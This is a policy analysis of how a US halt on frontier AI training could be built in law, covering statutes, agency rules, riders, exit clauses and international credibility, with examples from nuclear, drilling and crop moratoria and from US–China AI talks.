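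A pause that prohibits fine-tuning, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, could create the same problem for AI safety researchers. Training a model to deceive, in order to test whether a monitoring tool can detect the deception, might well be illegal because it modifies the model. Few universities would risk prosecution under an unclear law, so if Congress wants that research to continue during a halt, it should define the exemption in the statute.

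### Which route is easier to plan around

An open pause is easier for companies and researchers to plan around than a vague safety standard if it has a fixed end date and a measurable scope. Without an end date, it loses much of that advantage. Developers under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would have to guess how quickly a new department could hire staff and write rules. They would know that they had to stop, but developers under an unmeetable standard would soon learn the same from the first few refusals.

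An unknown end date hurts some companies more than others. Suppose a pause has a one in five chance of ending each year, so that it lasts five years on average. The project in the earlier example would be worth about 55 under this pause, slightly more than the 51 under a pause of exactly five years, because the chance of an early end more than makes up for the chance of a late one. The company in that example has spent nothing and can wait. A company that has already hired researchers and bought chips is worse off. It would keep its team through a two-year pause but break it up for a ten-year one, and if it doesn't know which is coming, either decision may be an expensive mistake.

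A safety standard has one real advantage for a company trying to plan. The company can improve its safety work, apply and learn from the answer, whereas no amount of effort shortens a fixed pause. But this helps only if the agency explains its refusals and is open to approving someone. Otherwise the company pays for an application and learns nothing it can use in the next one.

Some supporters of a halt would welcome uncertainty about the rules if it drove investors away. They reason that if frontier AI might kill everyone, every cancelled data center is a benefit, and a vague standard could slow the industry even before an agency applies it. They can state this view openly. Economists do not refute it by adding up the lost investment, because these supporters want that investment to stop.

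However, doubt is an unreliable way to achieve this. In the worked example, a company that believes it must invest today or lose its chance goes ahead, because the project is still worth 9. If it knew the answer, it would invest only when the government was going to allow the work. Doubt could therefore lead the most competitive developers to build data centers that a clear ban would have prevented, giving them a large financial stake in defeating the ban. Doubt may also deter companies that would have built tools for testing models or used AI in ways the halt was not meant to restrict.

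Congress can make either route more predictable. If officials may change the computing threshold every year, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act provides, the statute could require a year's notice before a lower threshold takes effect, except in emergencies. For a safety standard, Congress could borrow from the FDA, which lets companies ask it to agree in advance that the design of some drug trials is adequate. The FDA cannot normally go back on this agreement unless it discovers an important scientific problem after the trial has begun. An AI developer could likewise submit its plan for a safety case before it built a data center or spent anything on training, so that it would learn early if the regulator was rejecting every plan.

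## Making a halt last and bringing it to an end

A company can plan around a three-year pause only if it expects the pause to last three years. Opponents will try to end it sooner, and some supporters may try to keep it after the danger has passed. How easily either side succeeds depends partly on the legal form of the halt.

### What it takes to undo each kind of halt

| Kind of halt | Who can end it | What they must do | How it can fade without repeal |
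|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | Pass a new law, usually with 60 Senate votes to end debate | The President doesn't enforce it, or Congress cuts the fines |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress and the President | Repeat notice and comment, or pass a joint resolution soon after the agency issues the rule | The agency grants waivers |
| Enforcement policy | The agency | Issue a new memo | The agency stops bringing cases |
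| Executive order | The President | Sign another order | Officials stop applying it |
| Yearly spending rider | Either chamber of Congress, or the President | Refuse to accept it in the next spending bill | It lapses unless Congress renews it |

Executive orders are the easiest to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which made developers report on their models, lasted until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Enforcement policies are nearly as easy to undo, though courts sometimes protect people who have relied on one. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a policy that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country illegally as children, because officials had not properly considered how people had relied on it. Few people could claim to have relied on a halt in the same way.

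To repeal a rule, an agency has to go through notice and comment again and explain why the evidence no longer supports the rule. This often takes a year or more, and a court can send the repeal back. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule more quickly, by a joint resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, if it acts within about 60 working days. If a rule arrives near the end of one Congress, that period starts again in the next. So if an agency finished an AI standard in the autumn of 2028 and opponents of the standard won the elections, Congress could cancel it by the following spring.

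Congress used the act only once before 2017, then 16 times in the following two years. The President can veto a resolution, so the act matters most when a new President inherits rules from the other party. The act also bars the agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. If Congress cancelled a safety standard this way, the agency might never be able to restore it by itself.

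A statute has the strongest formal protection, but opponents can weaken it without repealing it. In 2025 Congress left fuel economy standards in law but cut the fine for missing them to zero, using a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress could weaken an AI ban that relied only on fines in the same way.

A President can also decline to enforce a statute, and courts rarely order the government to prosecute anyone. After the Supreme Court upheld the law on the sale of TikTok, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, but he kept renewing the instruction until a group of investors took over TikTok's American business a year later.

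An AI developer that relied on such a promise would take a considerable risk, because the next administration could usually prosecute or fine it for violations up to five years old. A ban with prison sentences might therefore deter training even under a President who did not enforce it.

### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from the President by putting a commission in charge and letting him dismiss its members only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's removal of commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held that officials who wield executive power must answer to the President. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and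 the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules and deciding cases within the agency. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate ruling the same day.

An AI safety commission would make rules and decide cases, so a new President could almost certainly replace its members. A President who opposed a halt could appoint people willing to approve models, and one who supported it could dismiss members about to lift it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from such agencies.

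The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the President's party, and needs four votes to let a developer train a frontier model. The President's three appointees could not lift the halt alone, and dismissing the other two members would not help until the Senate confirmed replacements. If the law instead allowed training until four members voted to forbid it, the four-vote requirement would protect developers. A President could also nominate members of the other party who agreed with him about AI, so the rule would slow him down but not guarantee an independent view.

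Waivers can loosen a halt with much less publicity. Federal law requires oil refiners to use a certain amount of biofuel, but lets the EPA exempt small refineries that face hardship. The agency granted seven exemptions for 2015 and 35 for 2017, and did not publish the refineries' names. The rule had not changed, but it covered far less fuel. Waivers for two or three frontier AI developers could end a halt almost completely, because there are so few of them. Congress could require the agency to publish each waiver before it took effect, with the developer's name and the reasons, so that competitors that had stopped training would know whom to sue.

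### How long laws and programs survive

Political scientists have found that federal laws change more often than the obstacles to repeal would suggest. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that the politics at the time a major law passed, and in later years, helped predict how soon Congress amended it. Sponsors can therefore affect a halt's future through the coalition they build to pass it.

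*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracks every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003 and finds that many ended, contrary to the common belief that government programs never die. Changes in the balance of parties in Congress strongly affected whether a program survived and how much money it received. On this evidence, an AI halt passed mainly with Democratic votes in 2027 would be in danger once Republicans regained Congress.

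A halt could be either more or less durable than a spending program. A program needs money every year, while a ban with no end date stays in force if Congress does nothing. But a program creates beneficiaries, such as farmers or hospitals, who notice any cut and lobby against it. An AI halt would create a few very rich opponents but no comparable group of defenders.

### California's ban on new nuclear plants

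California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear plants is probably the conditional moratorium with the longest record. Activists had put Proposition 15, a measure restricting nuclear power, before the state's voters. The legislature passed a milder package, and the proposition failed. Under the new law, the state Energy Commission could not approve a new nuclear plant until it found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste.

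The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), has an unusually careful procedure for ending its ban. After making its finding, the commission must report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days. Either chamber can reject the finding by a majority of its members, but it must give reasons and, as far as possible, explain how the commission could correct it. The commission then reconsiders, and if it reaches the same conclusion, only a statute passed by both chambers can stop it. One chamber alone can therefore only delay the end of the ban. Congress could not copy the one-chamber rejection, because the *Chadha* ruling forbids it, but it could still require reasons and a second review.

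Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode the ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in 1983. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the ruling surprised many observers. Justice Byron White's opinion, published by FindLaw, gives the federal government complete control over nuclear safety but lets states decide whether they need a plant and can afford it. A state ban based on safety would therefore have failed. California maintained that its concern was economic, because reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down. A legislative committee had made the same argument in 1976.

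The utilities pointed out that the law had grown out of a campaign about safety. White replied that the Court should not get drawn into California's "true motive", partly because legislative motives are hard to establish. The ban thus survived because of its stated purpose, whether or not that purpose motivated most legislators. States that want to pause AI could face the same problem if Congress gave a federal agency sole control of AI safety, unless the federal law expressly preserved their powers.

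The case also shows that courts can rule early on an open ban. The utilities had also challenged a section that made the commission decide, plant by plant, whether there was enough temporary storage for waste. The Court refused to rule on that section because nobody could know whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. It agreed to rule on the ban at once. A plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and according to FindLaw's text, Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before giving notice that it would apply. A pause on AI training could likewise reach the Supreme Court within a few years and be fairly secure afterwards, while a safety standard might remain in doubt until the agency had refused someone.

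Congress nearly ended California's ban on new nuclear plants in 1982 without any new disposal technology. Without debate, the Senate adopted an amendment declaring that a new federal law on nuclear waste met any legal requirement for an approved technology. The House removed the amendment, partly to avoid affecting the court case over the ban. An AI pause that ended when another body approved a safety method could lapse the same way, through a declaration that the method existed.

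### Repeal without meeting the condition

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts 14 states that restricted new nuclear plants, starting with Rhode Island in 1974. None repealed its law until 2016. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* lists six that have now repealed theirs: Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), and Illinois and New Jersey (both 2026). World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still have their restrictions. It also mentions partial restrictions in Connecticut and on Long Island in New York, which may explain why other counts differ.

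None of the six repeals followed the opening of a permanent waste site, because the country still has none. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but President Obama withdrew support for the project. Kaufman recounts in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* that government auditors later concluded his administration had political rather than technical reasons. The law still requires Yucca Mountain to come first, and few politicians want to offer a site in their own state. So the states had made their bans depend on a decision that politicians gained little from making.

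When New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed the repeal in April, she said her state's condition "cannot be met." The new law requires safe storage that complies with federal rules, which existing plants already provide. According to *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026), California legislators now worry less about waste than about meeting the state's clean energy goals, but the state's ban remains. In February the legislature had a bill before it to exempt advanced reactors, but the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September only requires an assessment of new nuclear plants.

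Politics can also prolong or revive a halt. Kaufman (2026) reports in *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* that a study in Hawaii recommended in December 2025 that the state keep its ban on nuclear power. A New York state senator is planning a new two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

The nuclear record suggests that an unmet condition could keep an AI halt in force for decades but might not determine when it ends. Legislators may drop the condition once they want the technology badly enough. If sponsors want the end of the halt to depend on safety research, they should give someone the duty and the money to do that research rather than leave it to a body that can ignore the problem.

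### Bans that Congress renews every year

A rider is a clause in a spending bill that bars the government from spending money on a particular activity. It lasts only as long as the spending bill, usually a year. Starting with the 1982 budget, Congress used riders to stop the Interior Department from selling new oil leases, at first off parts of California and later along most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. It renewed the ban through 2008.

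If Congress has a 95% chance of renewing a rider each year, the chance of 26 renewals in a row is 0.95^26, or about 26%. The drilling ban lasted because many coastal politicians of both parties wanted it. It also helped that when Congress can't agree on a new budget, it normally extends the old one, riders included.

Petrol passed $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008, and voters' priorities changed. In July President George W. Bush lifted the ban on offshore drilling that presidents had maintained by executive order since 1990, and that autumn Congress let its parallel ban lapse. Much the same policy had existed in two legal forms, and both ended within three months.

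Yet California's coast has stayed closed to new federal leases in the 18 years since both formal bans ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Can California stop Trump from drilling off its coast?* (2026) reports that the last leases date from 1984, and attributes the lack of new ones largely to public opposition after a 1969 oil spill near Santa Barbara. The Trump administration now proposes to open the whole coast. In a July poll, 63% of Californians opposed more drilling, and in September the state banned the use of equipment in its waters to support new federal leases.

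Since December 2015 another rider has stopped the FDA from considering clinical trials in which scientists would create or modify an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Researchers can't start a trial until the agency has received their application, and the rider treats any such application as never received. A House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft in 2019, but the full committee put it back. The FDA has also read the rider as covering the replacement of a mother's faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), which Britain permits under licence.

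A rider can therefore stop private work only where the law already requires an agency's permission. Congress could not halt AI training today by cutting off an agency's money, because developers need no licence. If Congress passed a licensing law, opponents of AI could later turn it into a halt with a one-sentence rider forbidding the agency to accept applications. Supporters of AI could also use a rider to deny money for enforcing a ban.

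### The coal plant standard

The EPA's limit on carbon dioxide from new coal plants is a test of how well a demanding agency rule survives hostile administrations. In 2015, under President Obama, the agency set the limit at 1,400 pounds per megawatt-hour of electricity. A new plant could meet the limit by capturing part of its carbon dioxide and storing it underground, or by burning some natural gas along with the coal. Critics called the limit a ban on new coal plants, because hardly any plant had used carbon capture at full scale.

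In 2018 the first Trump administration concluded that carbon capture was too expensive and not available widely enough. It proposed raising the limit for large plants to 1,900 pounds, which an efficient plant could meet without capture, but never completed the change. The Biden administration withdrew that proposal in 2024 and left the 2015 limit in place, but adopted new capture requirements for existing coal plants and some new gas plants. In June 2025 the second Trump administration proposed repealing all federal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

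So the 2015 limit stayed in effect through the four-year term of a President who openly opposed it. But few companies wanted to build coal plants, because gas was cheaper, and the EPA had predicted that the limit would cost almost nothing for that reason. The first Trump administration would have had much more reason to finish its repeal if a company had been waiting to build, as AI developers would be from the first day of a halt.

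The limit also did not give anyone much certainty. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and in the ten years after 2015 a prospective owner would have faced three administrations with different plans for the rule.

### Whether statutes last longer

The evidence favours statutes, but by less than the comparison of procedures suggests. Laws that pass Congress usually have broad support, while Presidents often turn to agency rules and executive orders when Congress refuses to act. Statutes would therefore tend to last longer even if the legal form made no difference. A fair test would compare equally popular policies in different forms. The drilling bans come close to such a test. The statute renewed each year and the executive order ended at almost the same time, though a statute with no end date might have survived.

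People also tend to remember the halts that lasted, which is why California's nuclear ban is famous. It lasted partly because utilities across the country had largely stopped ordering reactors, so the ban had little effect on them for decades. Kaufman points out that nuclear construction stalled in every state that opened its electricity market to competition. States began repealing their bans when demand for power rose and climate policy made reactors attractive again. A halt on frontier AI would forbid something that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to do, so it would probably face pressure for repeal much sooner.

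A statute reliably protects a halt from sudden formal change. A new President cannot repeal it on inauguration day, and an agency cannot rewrite it. This protection matters a good deal to supporters of a halt whose main fear is the next election. But if the halt turns out to be a mistake or the danger passes, Congress would find the law hard to repeal.

### Choosing how a halt ends

The most important choice in an exit clause is whether the halt lapses or continues if nobody acts. Congress often fails to act even when most members want it to, so this default can determine whether the halt continues.

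A fixed date can end a halt too early. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 without a renewal, although President Bush had said he would sign one. Short terms increase this risk because they require more renewals. If the danger from AI remains and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a one-year halt has a 59% chance of being renewed five times in a row. A five-year halt needs one renewal in the same period, so its chance is 90%. Short terms can also lead to a permanent halt if renewal becomes a habit. The American moratorium on nuclear tests began with a nine-month pause in 1992 and continued for decades.

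Requiring a new vote makes the opposite mistake more likely. Suppose researchers have solved the safety problem, but the halt continues until an agency, the House, the Senate and the President all agree to end it. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or about 41%. The true figure would be higher if the same party controlled all four or if they found the same evidence convincing, and lower if any of them feared blame for a later accident.

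A factual trigger avoids some of this politics, but researchers may never meet the condition, as with nuclear waste, or may meet it without removing the danger. If an unsafe method has a 5% chance of passing the required test each year, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten years. The statute could require a second team to repeat the result with new models, which would reduce that risk but also delay a safe method.

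Relying on an agency finding lets officials weigh evidence that Congress could not foresee, and gives the President most of the control. Officials also control how long a halt lasts if they must complete a task before it ends, as in the 2014 pause on virus experiments and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Congress can combine these devices by halting training for five years, letting the agency end the halt earlier if researchers pass a published test, and guaranteeing a vote on renewal six months before the end date. Legislators would still have to choose what happens if that vote fails. People who think frontier AI could kill everyone would want the halt to continue by default, because a needless delay is easier to correct than a catastrophe. Those who doubt that danger and expect AI to bring new medicines soon would want the halt to lapse unless a majority voted to renew it.

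The way a halt ends also affects safety. Developers may buy more chips and improve their algorithms during a halt. If the law then lifted a limit on computation all at once, they could train models far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied. A statute could instead raise the limit in steps. If a limit of 10^26 operations doubled every six months, it would reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, and researchers could examine the models at each level before developers moved to the next.

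## Making a halt credible to other countries

A foreign government deciding whether to slow its own AI work would need to judge whether American developers had really stopped and would stay stopped. Statements from the US government would not settle this, because an administration that planned to continue in secret would say the same things as one that meant to stop. The legal form of a halt is better evidence if it would do serious damage to an administration that was only pretending to stop.

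### Why a signal has to be costly

A costly signal is an act that reveals a government's intentions because a government without those intentions would lose too much by it. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a government, perhaps because rivals then slow down too. Under an open pause, a sincere government loses 4 in progress. A government that means to continue secretly loses 15, because it must hide chips and staff, do without commercial developers and risk exposure by leaks. Only the sincere government gains from the pause, so adopting it is a credible signal. If the law instead sets a safety standard that officials can secretly waive, the sincere government still loses 4, but the other loses only 2. Both governments then gain from passing the law, so passing it doesn't show that a government is sincere.

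| Measure | Sincere government gains | Government that means to continue gains |
|---|---|---|
| Open pause | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Standard with quiet waivers | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Only the sincere government adopts the pause, so observers can believe it. They learn nothing about sincerity from the standard, which both kinds of government would adopt, so they would stop giving full credit for it. If they had thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the government was sincere, adopting the standard would be worth 5, and both kinds of government would still come out slightly ahead. If they had thought the chance was only 30%, it would be worth 3, and a sincere government would not adopt it because it would lose 4 by doing so. Quiet waivers therefore do the most harm between countries that already distrust each other.

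The secrecy of the waivers, rather than the safety standard itself, makes the halt less credible to other countries. An openly legislated pause with a classified exemption would have the same problem, while a safety standard could be a fairly good signal if the agency had to publish its waivers.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by spending up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they later break their word. Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the idea of tying one's hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because a leader who keeps a promise never incurs the penalty. But the method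 also makes war more likely, since leaders on both sides may be unable to back down.

An AI pause would impose sunk costs through idle chips and lost sales, but most of these would fall on companies, and a foreign government might discount losses that the President does not bear. The pause would also tie the government's hands to the extent that Congress would struggle to repeal it. Fearon's added risk of war corresponds here to the risk that the United States might be unable to resume work after a rival broke its word.

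Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with distinguishing signals from commitments, which earlier writers had often confused. A signal shows what a government wants now, while a commitment restricts what it can do later. If President Trump signed a pause in 2027, observers would learn something about him but very little about whoever takes office in January 2029. To judge whether the pause would last under the next president, they would have to look at how hard it is to undo.

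Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make a country's promises more credible, although many diplomats think they make a President an unreliable partner. She reasoned that when legislators take part from the start, foreign governments find out early what the country will accept, and the executive can't easily reverse what the legislature has approved. She found that European countries whose parliaments closely supervised their ministers tended to be better at carrying out the European rules those ministers had agreed to. This supports a pause that the legislature openly enacts over one imposed through an agency's safety standard, though legislators may simply take more interest in policies that would have lasted anyway.

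Chinese officials have reason to doubt that a statute will bind an American President, since Trump declined for a year to enforce the law on the sale of TikTok. Martin's argument is also of little use to China in reassuring the United States, because the Chinese legislature rarely, if ever, blocks what the Communist Party leadership wants.

### Whether voters punish broken promises

Hand-tying often relies on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back out of a public commitment. Michael Tomz tested for this damage in an experiment published in 2007. He asked roughly a thousand American adults to consider a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the President had stayed out, and others that the President had threatened to push the invaders back and then done nothing. The outcome for the neighbour was the same, but disapproval of the President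 was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

Later work suggested that audience costs have a smaller effect in practice. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them. In experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, a President who justified backing down by citing new information lost much less support. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that part of the penalty Tomz measured came from people who disliked the threat itself.

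Stephen Chaudoin's experiment on trade agreements may be more relevant to an AI halt, because it concerned a promise of restraint. People without strong views on trade disapproved when a President broke an agreement, but those with strong views mostly judged the policy itself. If Americans formed strong views on AI, opponents of a halt would welcome its end, and a President could tell everyone else that new evidence showed China was cheating. A foreign government would be unwise to rely on American voters alone to keep a halt in place.

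The choice between an open pause and a safety standard still affects how large the penalty for ending the halt would be. A President who ended an open pause would visibly break a public commitment. Under a safety standard, the President's agency could accept weaker evidence and the President could still claim to have kept the commitment, which was only that approved models would be safe.

### The nuclear test moratorium

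The closest American precedent for using an open halt as a signal to other countries is the law that stopped U.S. nuclear testing. Russia had stopped testing in 1991 and France in April 1992. In June 1992, President Boris Yeltsin told congressional leaders he was disappointed that the United States would not do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disputed that an American halt would discourage countries like Iraq and North Korea from seeking nuclear weapons.

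On 3 August the Senate voted 68–26 for an amendment by Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*, an environmental group's voting guide, summarises the amendment's three stages: no tests for nine months, then up to 15 tests over about three years to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, then no tests after 30 September 1996. Under the original text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, this final prohibition "is lifted" if a foreign state tests after that date. President George H. W. Bush signed the spending bill that contained the amendment.

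President Clinton extended the moratorium and used none of the 15 permitted tests. In 1996, while countries were negotiating a worldwide ban, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment that could have allowed more tests. Clinton's administration opposed it, warning that it could derail the talks. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, quoted in the Congressional Record, credited the moratorium with "a significant contribution" to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September, six days before the final stage of the American law began.

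It is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Russia and France had stopped first, and the Cold War was over. China kept testing until July 1996, nearly four years into the American moratorium, and France resumed for a few months in 1995 and 1996. Both countries then signed the treaty. At most, the record supports the claim that the moratorium made an agreement easier to reach, since the United States could hardly have asked others to give up tests while carrying out its own.

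The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds. Other governments had negotiated with a President who could not get his own legislature to approve the result. Martin thinks involving the legislature early prevents this problem. For AI, a President could seek an agreement that both chambers approve by ordinary legislation, as Congress does with most trade deals, though the agreement would still need 60 Senate votes.

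The American ban on nuclear testing was written to lift if another country tested. India and Pakistan both did in 1998, but Clinton did not resume testing. By then the United States could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and wanted to persuade other countries to join the test ban treaty, so it kept the halt going after the legal duty had lapsed.

### Europe's undeclared halt on modified crops

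The European Union approved no genetically modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003, though it never adopted a measure to halt approvals and companies could still apply under the existing law. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe a political decision to withhold approvals until governments could agree on a stricter system.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified products. The European Commission denied ever banning safe modified crops and pointed to more than 30 approved products, according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006). The WTO panel disagreed. It found that five member states, the Commission or both had prevented approvals, and that the halt affected every application pending in August 2003, according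 to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations legal database.

The panel found that Europe had caused "undue delays", according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, an American government summary. The panel treated the halt as a decision to postpone answers, so it found that Europe had breached only a procedural duty. The Oakland Institute, which campaigns on land and food policy, reports in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that the panel dismissed the other claims against the general halt, and that it recommended no action on the halt because Europe had since approved a product. The institute also notes that an openly adopted moratorium might be lawful in some circumstances.

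Outsiders could easily detect this halt because approvals had visibly stopped, but they had no assurance about how long it would last. The Commission could hardly promise to maintain a policy it denied having, and nobody had stated a condition that would end it.

The complainants also had to show only that some products were being held up. A Chinese official judging an American AI halt would need to know that no important training run was continuing anywhere, which a list of refused applications cannot establish.

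An American safety standard might lead to a similar trade dispute if it kept foreign models off the market. The agreement in the crop case covers food safety, pests and disease, so a foreign developer's government would probably have to rely on other trade rules. The United States could invoke national security, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to decide cases since 2019, so the dispute would damage trust more than it would threaten the standard. A pause that only forbids training inside the United States would give foreign sellers much less reason to complain.

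### What outsiders could check

Under an open pause, anyone abroad could read the computing limit, the penalties and the end date. They could also follow prosecutions and lawsuits, and read what public companies told shareholders about cancelled projects. Under a safety standard, they could read the rule, but most of the evidence would be confidential, and they might not know whether a refusal meant that the developer had failed or had withdrawn a weak application to try again. If the standard applied only to release, they would learn nothing from it about training.

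Neither route lets outsiders see what the chips are doing. Satellites can find a large data center and help analysts estimate its power use, but a data center serving customers can look much like one training a new model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a verified limit might require. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory and install mechanisms that detect forbidden training. If nobody trusted those mechanisms, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would also shut down existing models, which most pause proposals would leave in use.

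Barnett considers tracking feasible at present because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Better algorithms could undo this advantage. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in three years training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 3,700 chips at the lowest rate and less than one at the highest. The highest rate probably could not last that long, but even the lowest would leave inspectors looking for much smaller sites.

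European regulators would see more than Chinese ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training compute for a model meant for the European market passes 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can demand documents. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

### Military and secret work

A domestic ban on AI training might not bind the American government. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government, a rule the Supreme Court applied to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A law providing that "no person may train" a frontier model could therefore leave the Defense Department free to train one. A safety standard that requires "developers" to apply for approval would raise the same doubt. If Congress wants foreign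 governments to believe that all training has stopped, the statute should name federal agencies and their contractors.

A rival would still have to guess about classified programs. Barnett warns that countries may refuse inspectors access to military data centers, which is a problem even if nothing is happening inside, because the other side can't check. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't help much either, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. But he notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project.

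Observers would also compare a civilian halt with what the military was openly doing. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). A Chinese planner who saw Congress stop commercial training while that command grew might conclude that the United States was moving its best work into secret programs.

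### The US–China dialogue so far

The United States and China agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

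The channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

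Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By the standard of the worked example, the agreement is a weak signal, since a government that intended to ignore it would have lost almost nothing by agreeing to it. The two governments also confirmed another round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

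None of these agreements limits training. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, but that Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle the technology's growth.

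The talks suit a safety standard better than a pause. Officials who exchange testing methods could eventually recognise each other's results, and China already requires security assessments before companies release many AI services to the public. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese financial news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could adopt these requirements for its own protection even if it doubted the other, whereas a pause requires both to give up something they think their rival wants.

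### The danger of stopping alone

Opponents of a halt argue that if the United States stops first, it gives up its lead. Bessent told CNBC that the country "must stay ahead", because its own laboratories are the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, agrees that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind. On this view, a pause could set the United States back even if China fully believed it, because China might respond by speeding up.

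Some supporters reply that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the most advanced AI. Others would keep the halt short to limit how much of the lead is lost. If American developers were nine months ahead and Congress stopped them for three months, a rival moving at their former pace could close at most a third of the gap. In that time, China could show whether it was willing to respond.

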